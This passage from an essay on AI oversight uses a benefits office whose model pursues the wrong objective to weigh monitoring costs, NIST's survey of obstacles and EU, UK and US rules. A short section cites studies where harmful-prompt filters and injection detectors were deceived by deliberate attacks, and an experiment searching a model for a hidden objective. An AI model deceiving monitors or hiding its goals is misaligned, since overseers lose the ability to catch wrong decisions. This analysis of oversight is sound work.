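The office cares most about the last policy. The obstacle there is missing evidence, which unlimited computing power would not give a monitor.

The office's current model is also much simpler than the programs in the proof. It does a fixed number of calculations on each claim and then stops, so the office could in principle determine whether it would ever cut off somebody within the yearly limit, though this may take too long. Großmann reports that verifying even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case. But Großmann agrees that some restricted systems are easier to verify and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable.

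A developer can also choose a design that is easy to verify. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can check an arbitrary model, but point out that people can build systems from a finite set of operations they have already proved to be aligned. They recommend designing for alignment from the start and requiring every system to finish within a finite number of steps.

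Other work that Großmann cites gives better reasons to doubt monitors for general-purpose language models. Sarah Ball and colleagues constructed models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In another 2026 study, detectors of malicious instructions hidden in an agent's input did little better than chance when the attack manipulated the context. These findings concern deliberate attempts to deceive a monitor, not a payslip that looks suspicious by accident.

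Großmann is also right that rare failures add up. If a monitor misses a serious error in one decision out of 10,000, the benefits office would have about one such error a month, which appeals and random samples may uncover. At the same rate, a chatbot with a billion conversations a week would have 100,000 such errors a week.

Even a proof covering every possible claim would depend on a specification. Suppose engineers prove that a new model never stops payments to anyone whose income is within the yearly limit. If their definition of "income" includes money from fundraisers, the woman whose house burned down still loses her payments, even though the proof is correct.

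## What does oversight cost, and who is obliged to provide it?

Most of an office's spending on checks goes to caseworkers' time, because a check can reveal a wrong objective only if someone decides claims without relying on the model or its label.

### A budget for the benefits office

Suppose a caseworker needs half an hour to decide a claim afresh and costs the office £30 an hour. Auditing 20 per cent of 10,000 monthly claims would then take 1,000 hours and cost £30,000 a month. If each person works about 150 hours a month, the office needs six to seven full-time staff for the audit.

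By the earlier sample-size calculation, the office needs about 7,680 files to detect a difference between wrongful-refusal rates of 10 and 12 per cent. Auditing them takes 3,840 hours. Six to seven people could finish in about four months, two people in a year, and one person working a third of the time in 77 months. The slowest audit costs the least per year but the same in total, and the worse-treated group suffers 100 extra wrongful refusals for every month of waiting.

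The size of the difference and the choice of files affect the total much more:

| Difference to detect | Files | Hours | Total cost | Full-time staff to finish in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11%, all claims | 29,500 | 14,750 | £442,500 | 25 |
| 10% and 12%, all claims | 7,680 | 3,840 | £115,200 | 6.4 |
| 10% and 14%, all claims | 2,060 | 1,030 | £30,900 | 1.7 |
| 10% and 40%, stopped claims of steady and uneven earners | 60 | 30 | £900 | Less than 0.1 |

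An office can use the £900 test only if it already suspects uneven pay. Caseworkers could find grounds for that suspicion by deciding 120 randomly chosen stopped claims, which would take 60 hours and cost £1,800. About 30 of these stops would be wrong, and about 24 of those would involve uneven pay. The office could then find the fruit picker's problem and confirm it on fresh files for £2,700 in all, less than a tenth of the monthly cost of the 20 per cent audit.

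It would still need the monthly random sample of 200 claims to learn about wrongly paid claims and errors that appear later. If two caseworkers decide each claim separately, the sample takes 200 hours and costs £6,000 a month, or £72,000 a year.

Half an hour per file is probably too little for cases like the landlord's, because somebody has to obtain and read bank statements. If every file took two hours, the sample would cost £24,000 a month. The office could instead have one caseworker spend an extra hour and a half on 20 of the 200 files, which would add only £900 a month. Twenty files a month are too few to measure the rate of hidden rent precisely, but over a year they would show whether it is common.

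Automated monitoring costs far less than human review. Anthropic's researchers estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs about $49, which would pay for little more than an hour of a caseworker's time. An owner with a small budget will therefore be tempted to monitor whatever software can measure without new human decisions, and such measurements often fail to show that a system has the wrong objective.

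### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists cost as one of many obstacles to monitoring. The researchers reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, with experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 from universities and industry. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and the researchers classified excerpts from the papers in the same way.

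They distinguish six kinds of monitoring. The benefits office could use all of them, but only some could reveal that its model has the wrong objective:

| Kind of monitoring | NIST's question | What it could reveal in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Drift, and a wrong objective if the office has a reference standard |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Crashes and lost records |
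| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Letters that claimants cannot understand, and complaints with a common cause |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Fraudsters who have learned which claims the model passes |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to laws and directives? | Unlawful stops, if somebody compares decisions with benefit law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Rising rent arrears among seasonal workers |

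The word "continue" in the first question implies that the system once worked as intended, but the benefits office's model never did. Participants did ask whether anyone had established a baseline and how far a system could depart from it before someone should act.

Rao and colleagues sort the obstacles common to all six kinds into five groups: methods, visibility, pace of change, incentives and resources. The problems with methods are the most relevant to a wrong objective. Participants said it is often unclear what to monitor, and that a measure suited to one use may not suit another. They also lacked good "ground truth", meaning answers known to be right. The benefits office has a further problem, because its investigators' decisions look like ground truth and it could easily use them as such.

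Oversight is also harder because the companies that develop, host and provide AI systems each have only part of the information needed to monitor them. An office that buys its model may never learn which label the supplier used. In an experiment cited in the study, teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Their success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

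Several other obstacles mainly affect the search for ordinary faults. Fragmented logs make it hard to trace a crash through several computers, and drift is hard to detect without fresh labels. Rapid change makes both kinds of fault harder to find, because a supplier's update can introduce a software bug or a new objective, and a person checking decisions by hand may not finish before the next update.

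Participants cited the cost of monitoring and the shortage of qualified AI experts as resource problems. For a specification error, the office may have even fewer of the experts it needs in benefit law. An engineer can confirm that the model accurately predicts investigators' cuts, but only someone who knows the law can see that many of those cuts were wrong.

The study records what practitioners and researchers consider difficult, but it does not test any method of monitoring. It focuses on generative AI, such as chatbots, though the researchers consider the ideas relevant to other systems. NIST's summary, *New Report*, lists several open questions, including how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing. For the benefits office, the budget above at least partly answers the first question, since a small sample every month costs less than a large audit and can detect an error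 that begins between audits.

### The operator pays and the claimant loses

Suppose each wrongful stop withholds £900 from a household. The office's 200 wrongful stops a month then withhold £180,000. Appeals restore £32,400 to the 36 people who win, and the office keeps the other £147,600. If the £6,000 monthly sample led to a correction, the office would lose that £147,600 as well as the cost of the sample. Finding wrongful stops is therefore a loss in the office's own accounts, even though the sample is plainly worth having when the households' money is counted too.

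Checking paid claims looks much better in those accounts. The model wrongly pays 300 claims a month, and at £900 each the office could save up to £270,000 by finding people like the landlord. A manager who cared only about the budget would audit paid claims and not stopped ones. The office would then correct only the errors that favour claimants and become steadily harsher, even though it could truthfully say that it audits its decisions every month.

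Compensation can change this calculation if it is large enough. In the Robodebt case, the Australian government unlawfully collected about A$751 million and agreed to pay A$587 million in compensation in two settlements. If it also refunded everything it had collected, it paid about A$1.78 for every dollar it took. A government expecting to pay at that rate would still come out ahead on average if the chance of a court ruling against it were below 56 per cent. This calculation leaves out legal costs, political damage and officials' motives other than money. But it shows why the prospect of even a large settlement may give a government little reason to look for errors when most errors never reach a court.

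Participants in the NIST workshops said that suppliers need customers who are willing to pay for monitoring, and that organisations have little incentive to report incidents. Some organisations that could supply useful information would also be harmed if it came out. For example, an insurer that wrongly denies treatment saves money unless the patient appeals, and a platform whose ranking provokes quarrels may gain traffic from them.

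McClune (2026) argues in *AI's human in the loop means you* that human oversight should cost a little at first and save a great deal later. This is a good argument for an owner who will bear the later cost, such as a bank that would lose money on bad loans, but a much weaker one for the benefits office, where most of the savings go to fruit pickers. Lawmakers therefore have a reason to require oversight or to pay an independent body to provide it.

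### What the law requires

Three sets of rules in the European Union and the United States now impose duties of this kind, though some have yet to take effect:

| Rule | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The provider, who develops a high-risk system | Design it so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer, who uses it | Assign overseers with competence, training and authority; monitor the system by following the provider's instructions; suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a serious risk |
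| EU AI Act, Article 72 | The provider | Collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation responsible for the personal data | Refrain from making significant decisions about people solely by automated means, with some exceptions |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Assess high-impact AI before use, monitor it afterwards and offer a way to appeal |

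The AI Act treats systems that help public authorities grant or withdraw benefits as high-risk. An office in the EU that built its own model would be both provider and deployer. It would have time to prepare, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

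Much of the Act assesses a system against its "intended purpose", the use that the provider describes in its own documents. If the benefits office writes that its model predicts which claims an investigator would cut, the model serves that purpose. If the office instead writes that the model identifies people who are not entitled to benefits, readers of the documents can question whether investigators' decisions are the right label. The provider also chooses and declares the accuracy metric, so it could report accuracy against those same decisions.

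This limits what Articles 14 and 26 can achieve. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to spot anomalies and unexpected performance, and to remain aware of automation bias, but the model is performing as expected when it stops the fruit picker's payments. Under Article 26, the deployer monitors the system using the provider's instructions. If these mention only error rates against the label, the deployer can follow them faithfully without discovering the problem.

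Article 72 goes a little further because it requires the provider's monitoring to show whether the system still meets the Act's technical requirements. Under one of these, in Article 10, the provider must examine its assumptions about what the training data are supposed to measure. That is close to asking whether an investigator's cut to a benefit is a good measure of entitlement. But providers assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses, including benefits, so the people who answer that question will probably be those who chose the label.

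Article 73 applies only once harm has occurred and somebody has recognised it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A wrongful stop might qualify if it amounted to unlawful discrimination, but a provider who believes the model works as built may not recognise it as an incident to report.

McClune complains that nobody explains how to enforce the requirement for a competent human overseer, or who that person should be. The complaint about enforcement is too strong for companies, which face fines for breaching these duties of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). The complaint is fairer for the benefits office, because each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

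The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already covers solely automated decisions. Article 22 allows them if a contract makes them necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law permits them and includes safeguards. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Green objects that organisations can avoid this rule by involving a human only nominally, but the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023. It ruled, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

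Under Article 22, a person could review the fruit picker's case, but nobody is required to examine the model's objective, and the reviewer may share the investigators' habits. The GDPR also lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a decision where Article 22 applies, which may help more. If the office replied honestly that its model predicts what an investigator would have cut, the fruit picker or his adviser would have what they needed to challenge the label.

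Rao and colleagues cite M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office sent to federal agencies in April 2025, for its requirements on continuous monitoring. For high-impact AI, an agency must document the system's intended purpose, assess whether the data are suitable for that purpose, arrange an independent review within the agency, and monitor the system for harmful effects. The memorandum comes closer to checking the objective than Article 14 or Article 26 does, because it requires the agency to compare the data with the purpose. However, the agency's chief AI officer can waive some requirements, and the memorandum does not bind the states, which run unemployment insurance and several other benefit programmes.

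None of these rules explicitly requires an owner to take a random sample of decisions and judge them by a standard independent of the label. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an outside audit, but the auditor calculates a ratio that reveals little about the objective. An office could therefore comply with every rule described here without spending the £6,000 a month needed to find out what is wrong.

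### Regulators' doubts about the human in the loop

Several official bodies questioned in 2026 whether putting a person into the process is enough. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws its members from both houses of the British parliament, examines how AI affects equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be well informed, and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

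Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government who writes in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act in the time available. Both sets of conditions make a reviewer more likely to reverse a wrongful stop. The committee's demand for independence is more useful for finding a wrong objective, provided it also rules out reviewers who share the investigators' habits.

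Financial regulators have raised a related doubt about keeping a human in the loop. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggest that retaining overall accountability is more important. British banks already have to name senior managers who are personally accountable for particular parts of the business. In the benefits office, a director accountable for the model's results could replace its label, which a caseworker cannot do. But she would also need the random sample to see the errors she was accountable for.

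Somebody who can prevent a harm must be accountable for it, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks British law often makes others accountable instead. It found that technology companies can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less powerful and less able to identify risks. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee blames this partly on laws that apply mainly when an organisation puts a system into use. If the benefits office had bought its model, the supplier would have chosen the label, but the office would have had to answer to claimants for the results.

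The committee recommended an independent oversight body and an AI Bill covering every sector, with stricter duties for riskier systems. However, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the government has since replied without committing to a bill or a statutory oversight body, and says it will keep the existing framework under review.

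A second parliamentary committee, on business and trade, looked mainly at the most capable AI models. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee found companies using different safety thresholds and judging for themselves whether their systems met them. The committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, technical experts to supply evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce those decisions.

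The same division of work would suit the benefits office. Parliament could decide how much worse a wrongful stop is than a wrongful payment, and a body outside the office could draw the monthly sample and publish its findings. If that body had its own budget and the power to suspend the model, the £147,600 the office keeps each month would no longer give the auditors a reason to avoid looking at stopped claims.
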